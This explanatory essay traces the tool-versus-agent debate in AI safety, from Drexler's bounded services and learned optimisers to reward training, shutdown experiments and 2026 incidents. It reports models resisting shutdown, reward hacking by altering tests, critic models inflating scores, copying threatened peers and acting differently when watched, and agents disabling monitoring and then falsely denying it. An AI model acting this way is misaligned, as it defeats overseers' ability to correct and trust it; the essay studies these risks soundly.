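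Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt which shows that competence requires knowledge of the world, but which takes the agent's goal as given. Suppose an AI agent must choose between treatment A, which helps only patients with a hidden condition, and treatment B, which cures 40 per cent of all patients. Experimenters vary the share of patients with the condition. If the agent switches from B to A when half of them have it, it must believe that A cures 80 per cent of those patients, because half of 80 is 40. Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, observers can extract an approximately correct causal model from any agent that chooses nearly as well as possible after every such change. But the observers need to know what the agent is trying to achieve, because many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour.

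### Services with a task, a budget and an end

The engineer Eric Drexler doubted that superintelligence had to be an agent, on the more practical grounds that companies usually build software to do particular jobs. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a growing collection of AI services instead of a single artificial mind. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One might translate documents, another design proteins, and a third check those designs for faults. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do nearly everything people wanted better than humans can.

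Suppose a town needs a flood barrier. One AI service gets a day of computing time to propose 50 designs. Other services estimate each design's cost and look for weaknesses, and then the council chooses. The design service needs no plan for the following week, because its work ends when it delivers the designs. It may still need to know a great deal. Drexler's example is translation, which can require broad knowledge of the world even though the task is only to turn one text into another.

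Drexler also answered an objection Karnofsky had often heard, that self-improvement must produce an agent. He expected AI to speed up AI research enormously, but through many services that help developers write code, run experiments and test new systems. No single program would need to rewrite itself or have a goal of becoming more intelligent.

One worry is that bounded services could together form an agent. A program might spend years sending tasks to other services, checking the results and sending out new tasks, even if none of those services ran for more than an hour. Drexler replied that a group of services doesn't automatically have a utility function, even if some members act like rational agents. Developers can also have one service criticise what another proposes, and make collusion difficult by using systems that differ in design and training and cannot negotiate with each other.

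These precautions depend on how people connect the services. In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Levine reports that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent supplied it. The incident shows that dividing work among many systems doesn't by itself prevent them from pursuing a common goal that no person chose. It doesn't refute Drexler's design, because the agents were not bounded services of the kind he proposed.

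Drexler's model also works only if AI services can compete with integrated agents, which Gwern expected to win. Drexler argued that a general agent would offer no compelling advantage over services that could do all the same work, including building specialised agents where customers needed them. He accepted that speed favours machine control in tasks such as missile guidance and financial trading, but he thought strategic decisions usually leave enough time for people to take excellent advice from AI and still decide for themselves. Human review does add proportionally little delay when the rest of a process is slow.

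His picture of many specialised systems has proved less accurate. Developers found that training one model on a wide range of data improves it at many tasks, and that building a separate model for each task is expensive. The leading models of 2026 are therefore generalists, and companies often use them as agents. A company can still make a bounded service out of a general model by giving it one task, limited permissions and a deadline, but these limits come from the surrounding software, not from the model's abilities.

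Drexler has since adapted his proposal to general models. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out in limited steps. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that animals have survival drives because evolution selected for survival, while developers select AI systems for doing useful work. This is a good reason not to assume that machines share animal drives, but it is less reassuring when the useful work is keeping a business running for years, since a system that shuts down early will do that job badly.

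### When training produces a second search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues explained how a network could come to pursue something else even if developers correctly reward only useful work. Training searches through possible settings of a network's internal numbers for ones that score well. If the network has to solve hard problems, training may find settings that make the network itself search through possible outputs or plans. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser (in plainer terms, a learned optimiser). Developers don't write the standard that guides the network's own search, so it may differ from the one they chose for training.

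Unlike the utility functions in Shah's argument, this definition doesn't apply to everything. A bottle cap keeps water in, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that. Whether a network is a learned optimiser depends on how it works inside, not on how good its results are. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People search for ways to get food, company and comfort instead, and some decide not to have children.

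A simple model suggests that training might favour a learned optimiser when a network has to handle many kinds of situation. Suppose training has a total effort P to divide among N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different approach. If all the effort goes into ready-made responses, each situation gets P/N. If f(x) of it first goes into a general search method that contributes x in every situation, each gets (P − f(x))/N + x. Say P is 1,000, and a search method that contributes 20 takes 600. With ten situations, ready-made responses alone provide 100 each, compared with 60 when training also builds the search method. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 24.

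Varied tasks therefore favour learned optimisers. So does pressure to keep a network simple, because a method for solving any maze takes less space to store than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory also favours them, because it lets the network keep intermediate results. Training a network to predict people may do the same, because a network that can represent how people pursue their aims could use the same machinery to pursue an aim itself. Developers can make learned optimisers less likely by limiting the computing time for each answer, building the search into ordinary code around the network, or training separate systems on narrow tasks. Hubinger and colleagues mention AI services as a way to keep tasks narrow while staying competitive. The broad training that made general models so useful removes the protection that narrow tasks provide.

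A learned optimiser's aim only has to earn a high score in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so nobody can tell from the scores which aim the agent has learned until it meets a blue door. A cleaning robot might learn to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It would clean floors well in training, then discover that it could collect more by vacuuming the soil out of a plant pot.

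The most dangerous possibility is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A system with an unintended aim has a reason to behave well until training ends if it understands that training could change that aim. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that learned optimisers can in principle arise wherever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that only predicts the next word. Training on prediction alone therefore doesn't logically rule out hidden aims.

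The theory also covers many harmless systems, such as a network that searches internally for the shortest route on a map and has no aim beyond it. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a network with an internal search would have a coherent aim, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether search is enough to produce one.

### What trained networks turned out to learn

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues had no clear example of a dangerous learned optimiser and expected such systems mainly in the future. Researchers have since found evidence for several parts of the theory in small networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its developers had not programmed it to plan, but the researchers could read its plans for each square of the board from its internal activity.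 They also saw signs that it considered variations on a plan, as a search would. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a Sokoban-playing network plans. Training can therefore produce something like a search that nobody programmed, although these networks plan only puzzle moves and are no more dangerous than a chess program.

Other experiments tested whether agents learn the intended aim. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still cross the level, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location. This resembles the red door example, but it doesn't show that the agent was a learned optimiser, because an agent with a fixed habit of heading for one spot would behave the same way.

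Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in what agents learn to pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained most of them again with a different object. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. Training had offered only one object at a time, so it gave the agents no reason to choose consistently between two.

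Brown and Young scored each object in the mazes using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents also kept some of their preference for features of the first object after training on the second, and reversing the order of training could change their preferences significantly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) similarly fits utility functions to the choices of language models. In the mazes, at least, the agents' behaviour was coherent enough for a short description to predict much of it, which is the kind of evidence that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't provide. But Brown and Young had rewarded their agents for reaching objects, so the experiment doesn't show that goals appear in systems trained only to predict.

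Prediction can go wrong in a related way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from an engineer who never makes a mistake in training. "This code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct" then fit every example equally well, but they give different answers when code is too complicated for the engineer to judge. The paper proves that an agent trained to agree with an evaluator may learn to imitate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator was always right. For tool AI this is a more ordinary danger than a hidden plan, because a system with no goals involving its users could still tell them what they would have believed anyway.

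### Proof, argument and bet

The proofs don't settle whether intelligence brings goals with it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent any preferences that meet their conditions, and Shah's construction gives every machine some utility function, so neither result can distinguish a tool from an agent. The proof about code labels shows that the same data can fit two policies, but not how often training will find the wrong one.

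Drexler's claim that services can do without a general agent is about engineering and markets, as is the claim that competition pushes machines towards coherent goals. Both could be partly right if companies used bounded services for most work and agents where speed or independence was profitable enough.

Claims about what large-scale training will produce are empirical bets. At the beginning of 2024, Evan Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that scaling up pretrained models would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. By November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had lowered this to 1 to 5 per cent, because training on prediction had continued to produce predictors rather than agents. Yoshua Bengio makes a similar bet when he argues that dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the data.

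Hubinger remained most worried about rewarding systems for long-run results in the world. In 2024 he had put the chance of catastrophe from this at 20 to 25 per cent. He thought developers had barely begun to train on such tasks, so the absence of disaster was little evidence about their risk. His example was an AI that runs a business to make money over a long period. Getting more resources and staying in operation would raise its profits, so training would directly reward the behaviour that Omohundro had predicted would follow from having goals alone.

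## 2020 to 2023: language models as predictors that can imitate agents

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, learned by predicting the next piece of text in a fixed collection, most of it from the internet. It was never rewarded for making money, winning a game or having any other effect on the world. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the trained network, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, could translate, answer trivia questions, do three-digit arithmetic and use a new word after reading one definition of it, all without separate training for any of these tasks.

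Users set a task by writing the beginning of a text. For a translation, they could write a few English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence. The most likely continuation is the French version of that last sentence. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 per cent right with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one worked example and 71.2 per cent with several. The last score equalled or beat those of systems trained for the test that also answered without looking anything up.

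This looked like a success for the tool view. Gwern had expected systems limited to computation to be less intelligent than agents, but GPT-3 was the most general program yet built and had no experience of acting. Its training also did not reward manipulating anyone, because its guesses could not change text that people had already written, whereas the bank forecaster could improve its score by causing a panic.

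Brown and colleagues were less sure that prediction would be enough. They wrote that useful systems such as virtual assistants "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions". They expected larger predictors to run into limits and suggested reinforcement learning as one possible addition.

GPT-3 also predicted something different from what Karnofsky's tool was meant to predict. His `predict` function estimated what would happen if someone took an action, whereas GPT-3 estimated which words would come next. Suppose 70 per cent of the web pages that ask a certain medical question go on to repeat a myth. An accurate predictor of those pages gives the myth a probability of 70 per cent, even if the network also contains the correct answer. (Scientist AI, a later design, tries to avoid this by tagging text as somebody's claim.)

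### The predictor and its characters

Suppose a story begins with a captain who has to get a shipload of grain past a blockade by Friday. To continue the story well, a language model has to produce the kind of plan such a captain would make. If the next chapter follows the officer searching the ships, the same model has to produce a plan for stopping the captain, so it imitates two people with opposite goals.

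In September 2022 an essay called "Simulators", by an author using the name janus, proposed terms for describing predictors that can imitate agents. The blog post *Janus Simulators* explains that janus thought GPT was a simulator rather than an agent, a genie or an oracle, and called the people and objects in its text "simulacra". In plainer words, the simulator is a predictor and the simulacra are its characters.

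Janus compared the predictor to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during a failed exam, but the failure reflects only the student's knowledge. Similarly, a language model that writes a foolish answer may only have imitated a foolish writer. A better predictor also reproduces a weak chess player's blunders more accurately, so a poor result with one prompt doesn't show the limit of what the model can do with another.

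The comparison also separates a character's goals from the predictor's. A character may beg the reader not to switch it off, but the predictor will just as readily continue with a scene in which someone switches it off. Janus argued that an agent that cared about predicting text would try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and prevent its own shutdown, and that nothing in GPT's training rewards any of this. A predictor can imitate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to its own, without adopting their goals.

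This is a good description of what training on text rewards, but it assumes that training produces a network that fits it. As the work on learned optimisers had shown, a network can score well for more than one reason. The distinction also does little to protect people who act on the text. If a user carries out the captain's plan, the grain gets through the blockade whether or not anything in the network had that goal. A fraudulent letter that a model writes in a swindler's voice can cheat its reader as effectively as a real swindler's.

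### Asking a predictor for useful work

A pure predictor writes whatever would probably follow the prompt, so its users need to describe a situation in which something useful would follow. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues worked out how users might do this safely with models somewhat better than people at particular tasks. They considered it the safest known way to get such work from a language model.

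"Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023) compares a language model to a machine that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events lead people to write text and developers collect and filter it. A prompt serves as a record of words the camera has already captured. The model has to infer what sort of world would produce those words, then predict what else the camera would record in that world. For example, a user could supply a record of a researcher starting a project and ask for the papers on the researcher's desk a year later. To predict those papers well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have discovered during that year.

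A prompt can specify only observations, such as what a camera records, not the facts behind them. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the recording looks the same as if the diamond were still there. Likewise, a prompt can include the claim that experts praised a report, but the model may predict a continuation in which the experts were wrong or the whole page is a joke.

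Small changes to a prompt can substantially change what a language model writes. Hubinger and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", which is the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. The model wrote that no single solution existed, probably a realistic prediction of what a page with that title would have said at the time. When they added "ARC Technical Report", after a research group that works on the problem, the model began a report that was supposed to present a full solution. The new text was hardly more informative, and it did not show whether the model had made its best attempt or only imitated a more confident author.

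When asked for a report from 2050, a model trained on old text may predict what someone today would write while pretending to live in 2050, instead of the better research the user wanted. Another version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as fake if they carried a date after 2022, but classified the same articles as real with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and some articles classified as fake when dated 2050 were classified as real when dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues suggested marking all training text with its true date and web address, so that users could ask for a future date in the same format.

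### When the likeliest author is a machine

The main danger they saw was that the model might predict what a machine would write instead of what a human would. A record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human champions in 1990, but by 2022 a strong enough game had to come from a computer. As machines improve at research, a prompt that describes brilliant research will increasingly suggest a machine author, and that machine might have harmful aims.

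There was a hint of this when GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article about the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". When the researchers asked for the author's name at the top instead, the model gave "Sophia". They took the first result as a sign that the model had recognised its own style, but OpenAI's further training of this version after pretraining may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

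Suppose a language model's prompt presents a complete solution to a famous problem, dated next month. The model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to people finding a solution by then. It assigns a one-in-10,000 probability to a hostile superintelligence already existing in secret and publishing a false solution to mislead readers. Given that the document exists, the hostile author is 100 times as likely as a human one, so about 99 per cent of the model's predictions should imitate the hostile machine. The imitation could be harmful even if the model isn't superintelligent, just as a clever person trying to write what such a machine would write might produce dangerous advice.

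The result depends heavily on guesses about the hidden machine. If only one in a hundred such machines would publish the document, the two explanations become equally likely. No one has shown that language models weigh possible authors this carefully. But the example explains why asking for a more impressive answer can make a prediction less trustworthy, even when the predictor has no goals.

Hubinger and colleagues looked for prompts that would make a model more likely to predict text by a human than by an AI. A user could describe a world in which a nuclear war had destroyed the chip factories but safety researchers had survived and kept working. Such a prompt makes it less likely that anyone builds a dangerous AI later, but it doesn't help if one already exists and can fake the evidence. Developers could also train only on text written before capable AI existed, but the model would then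 lack everything people have learned since. They could instead remove machine-written text from newer data, though a hostile AI might persuade people to write text that served its goals.

Users could also divide a project into many short pieces of research, each of which people could plausibly finish soon. If the model independently had a 1 per cent chance of imitating a hostile machine in each piece, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 pieces. Feeding each answer into the next prompt would increase the risk, because a year's research that appears overnight is harder to attribute to people. Formal proofs might be safe to accept from any author, but the researchers thought almost none of the work they wanted could be written as formal proofs.

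Their last suggestion was to request only work that a human could plausibly have written. That still allows a great deal, including research that people could do but haven't had time for. It rules out work that no conceivable human society could produce, because asking for that almost guarantees that the model will predict what a machine would write. A predictor of human writing may therefore be a good tool for speeding up research, but this method gives no safe way to use it as a superintelligence.

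### A loop that turns answers into actions

A language model by itself only returns text. A short program around it can carry out what the text proposes:

```
text = the user's goal + the commands available
repeat:
    reply = model(text)
    if reply contains a command:
        result = run(command)
        text = text + reply + result
    otherwise:
        show reply to the user and stop
```

Suppose a user wants to fix a broken order form on a web page. The program sends the model this goal and a list of commands for reading files, changing them and running tests. The model first replies with a command to open the file that contains the form. The program runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text. Next, the model proposes a change to one line, and then a test. If the test fails, the program adds the error message to the text. A competent programmer who had just seen that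 message would try something else, so the most likely continuation is a different repair.

The whole system is an agent because it acts, detects obstacles and tries again until the form works. This is true even though the program doesn't change the network's internal numbers, and a pretrained model still predicts text on every pass. Tallinn's "master" program of 2011 would have worked in much the same way.

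Later agents use the same basic loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which may run hundreds of commands before it returns to the user. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record approaches that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. The model's instructions specify which folders it may change and when it must ask permission.

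Because the commands pass through ordinary code, engineers have a clear place to put controls. They can remove `run`, which leaves a tool that suggests one step at a time, or make the program wait for a person's approval before each command. They can also let it read files but not change them. These controls work only if they cover every route to the outside world. For instance, Codex confines the commands that it runs through its own tool, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

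### The agent programs of 2023

Programmers wrote such loops within weeks of getting access to GPT-4 in 2023. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) describes Auto-GPT as one of the first examples of GPT-4 running without human intervention. A similar program, BabyAGI, listed tasks for reaching a goal, carried out the most important one, and used the result to add new tasks.

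They attracted much more attention than their results justified. *GAIA* (2023) tested assistants on 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as adding up a restaurant chain's food sales from a spreadsheet, excluding drinks. People answered about 92 per cent correctly. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that Auto-GPT with GPT-4 correctly answered 15 per cent of the easiest questions, fewer than 1 per cent of the middle group and none of the hardest. Overall it scored 5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4 without the loop. When a person chose additional tools for GPT-4 to suit each question, it scored nearly 15 per cent. At that time, human help with tools improved GPT-4's score more than the autonomous loop did, although *GAIA* cautions that Auto-GPT may have done badly partly because of how it called the model.

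Other tests found similar weaknesses. GPT-4 completed only 14 per cent of tasks on a set of realistic websites, according to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026). In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), agents built on GPT-4 could rent computers online, divide a job into parts and correct some errors, but they made up commands. The testers had to stop some runs because the agent kept repeating almost the same command.

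Small errors add up quickly in a loop. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, the figure rises to 82 per cent. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make an agent useful without any change to the loop.

Agents later improved greatly. The best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 65 per cent on a public set of 165 *GAIA* questions, which were different from the ones Auto-GPT had faced. Scores still depended on the scaffold, the code around the model. Claude Opus 4 scored 65 per cent with one scaffold and 58 per cent with another that cost two and a half times as much to run. By then, developers had also begun to train models on the results of their own actions, so these agents no longer relied on prediction alone.

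By September 2026 the complaints were about failures at much harder work than finding a number on a website. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on the same open problems as two human research teams. The agent did a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers because neither made substantive progress on its problem.

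### Who had predicted better

Karnofsky had lost some confidence in tools well before GPT-3. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had once suspected that experts ignored the Singularity Institute because they had something like his tool argument in mind, but he saw no AI researchers make that argument when *Superintelligence* appeared. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and about trained networks, which were harder to inspect than he had hoped. He still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that they would be infeasible.

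GPT-3 then made his original forecast look better than his revision. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, posted in April 2023, Ben_West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to judge the original forecast against those of Yudkowsky and Gwern. JP Addison answered that both sides had been fairly wrong. AI had become more general than the supporters of tools expected, yet it remained "extremely non-agentic", and Addison was surprised that so much ability had come without agency. Oliver Habryka disagreed, arguing that the models predict people, who pursue goals. He mentioned Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had tried to persuade users to prevent its shutdown. Addison replied that this was agentic compared with a rock, but much less so than one would expect from a system that could pass a law school entrance exam.

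They may have been describing different things. Sydney's pleading shows that a character in the text can have a goal, while Addison was thinking of how little GPT-4 could do by itself in early 2023.

The same question came up on LessWrong, where one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was winning the argument, because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Another thought the critics had been wrong to rely so often on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the room because it has orders to fill a cauldron. ChatGPT usually interprets such requests with common sense. The commenter argued that if the story were right about generally intelligent systems, GPT-4 should already have been making many absurdly literal mistakes. ChatGPT's common sense is real evidence that learning from human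 text helps a machine understand what people mean, but it is weaker evidence about what a machine will do once training rewards it for measured results.

In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo thought developers were heading for agents by default and would need to coordinate to avoid building them. He would consider himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to keep learning as they went, and coordination was not the reason. By 2026, agents were already running hundreds of commands for one request, which ruled out that outcome.

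In a 2021 online discussion of Karnofsky's old objections, Gwern claimed that he had won the argument. He wrote that promises to keep a person in charge of every military drone had not lasted a decade, and he thought GPT-3 had shown how blurred the line between tools and agents was. He compared agency to security holes in software, which appear by default and are hard to keep out, rather than to a feature that engineers have to add.

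The comparison fits the characters a language model imitates better than it fits the loop that runs Auto-GPT's commands. GPT-3 became able to imitate people with plans by learning to predict their writing, though nobody designed it to do so. But Auto-GPT could act only because someone wrote a program that ran its commands. Karnofsky was right that the step from calculating to acting could remain a separate instruction, but people added it as soon as they could, as Gwern had predicted.

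## 2024 to 2026: training on results, and the tests for unintended goals

Auto-GPT ran a text predictor in a loop, but the predictor had not been trained in that loop. From 2024, developers increasingly also used reinforcement learning, rewarding models for the outcome of a whole attempt at a problem. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned to reason at length before answering, and later models learned to complete whole programming tasks.

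### What a reward for finished work teaches

Suppose a developer uses this method to train a model to repair the broken order form. The model makes eight attempts, and after each one a program runs a set of tests. An attempt scores 1 if the form passes and 0 if it fails. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25. A common formula weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so the successes get +0.75 and the failures −0.25. Training then makes every step in the successful attempts more likely and every step in the failed ones less likely, without anyone having to know which steps caused the result.

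The repair agent's score depends on the state of the web page after it acts, unlike a score for predicting text. Training therefore strengthens whatever steps led to a high score, including trying something else when the first repair fails. That comes close to goal-directedness, although a network could still earn the reward through fixed habits if the tasks were short and similar.

The tests can't distinguish good routes to success from bad ones. If one of the two successful attempts fixed the form and the other altered the tests so that they would always pass, both get +0.75. If one of the six failed attempts stopped because the next step needed the owner's permission, it gets −0.25, the same as the incompetent attempts. Developers can protect the tests and reward asking for permission, but only where they foresee the problem.

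Researchers call altering the tests a reward hack. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks from the development of its Claude models. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this. The experiment shows that rewarding one kind of cheating can change a model's behaviour on tasks where that cheating isn't possible. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn.

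### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, then fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the human time increases. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025) put the horizon of leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

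Twenty-seven hours is how long the work would take a person, not how long the model runs. That is more than three working days, and the model still fails half the time on tasks of that length. The scale is also uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

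The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

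Models look less impressive in work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good argument against using the chart to predict what an AI employee could do next year. It is a weaker argument against METR's 27-hour figure, which comes from a different set of tasks and a lower standard of success.

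The gains are also concentrated where a computer can check the result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and noted that these fields are natural targets for reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes METR's results on some tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training on results has therefore helped agents most in the fields where people could also most easily check a tool's answers.

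### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

An agent that works for longer is more likely to be interrupted. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested how 13 leading models respond to an interruption, in a study that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines in detail. Each model was given a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, it received a message that its next request for a problem would start a program that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

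These models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers added such an instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they clarified that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when they told the model that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

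Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence that people couldn't shut down a machine that was about to cause a catastrophe, because the study used a single harmless task and most of the failures to stop came from one model. The point about one model is fair for the runs that included an instruction to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, which users rarely think to give, three models kept going almost every time.

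Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that more information could eliminate the resistance. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, all three complied every time. The models also complied when told they were being shut down so that the operators could wipe them and install a more capable system. A machine trying to preserve itself would then have had more reason to resist. The result fits the explanation that the models had resisted because they were trying to finish their maths and misjudged which instruction mattered more.

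A theorem by Elliott Thornley helps explain why the instruction matters. He considers an agent that can prevent its operators from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural ways to avoid the conclusion reject this assumption. He compares the problem to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but not once its owner has objected. GPT-5's results look similar, since it kept working when nobody had told it to accept shutdown and stopped when somebody had.

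### Consistent answers and protected peers

Schlatter's experiment tests for one unintended goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for a whole system of preferences. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They gave each outcome an average utility, and a spread to allow for a model not always giving the same answer. If two outcomes have average utilities one unit apart, and each has a spread of one unit, this method predicts that the model will choose the one with the higher average about 76 per cent of the time.

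More capable models gave more consistent answers. One measure was how often three choices formed a circle, as they did for the trading program that swapped coffee, tea and cocoa. Random answers would make a quarter of all sets of three circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow, and that developers may need to control these values directly instead of only correcting what models do.

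However, the models answered a questionnaire and did not have to bring about any of the outcomes. A model that got better at predicting human writing would also give more consistent answers, because a character who prefers tea to coffee on one page usually still does on the next. The results are strong evidence that a short description can summarise a large model's answers, but much weaker evidence that the model would take risks or break rules to get the outcomes it ranks highly.

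A 2026 study from the University of California tested how models act in staged scenarios. Fortune (2026) reports that a model acting as a critic graded other models, which would be shut down if they scored too low. Some critics raised the scores of weak models. Others interfered with the shutdown process or copied a threatened model to another server. In some cases the critic graded accurately when people appeared to be watching and protected the other model when they appeared not to be. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said the prompt didn't mention protecting other models.

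Eagerness to finish the job explains this less well than it explains the maths experiment, because a critic that inflates scores is doing its job badly. The researchers suggested two other explanations to Fortune. The models may be reproducing a pattern from human writing, in which people protect relatives and even strangers, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The behaviour became more common when the models had information that other models existed. But any prompt that introduces a colleague in danger also resembles the start of a familiar story, so this result fits both explanations.

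Anthropic has collected other cases of models working against their instructions, including by altering records, hiding a change to a program, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was standing in for the user. It describes such a model as pursuing "its own motivation", but the wording of the prompt can greatly affect how often this behaviour appears. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested versions of Qwen3, a Chinese model, on 76 scenarios about such things as avoiding shutdown and escaping monitoring. Another model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed this kind of strategy. For one version with 30 billion parameters, 82 per cent of answers did so when the prompt ended by stressing uninterrupted work, compared with 3 per cent when it ended by requiring openness and obedience to human overrides.

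The base model of the same size, which had only been pretrained, went from 60 per cent to 25. It could therefore write about avoiding shutdown before any assistant training, and it followed the safety instruction less reliably than the assistant did. In this test, further training made the model easier to control. But Hoscilowicz tested single written answers, not long tasks in which an agent has something to lose by obeying.

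### Ordinary jobs in October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases from real work and internal testing in which nobody had set out to tempt the agent. On 3 October an OpenAI agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat records. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later OpenAI discovered that another agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, had removed the monitor from a program it was moving so that the program would match an existing version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

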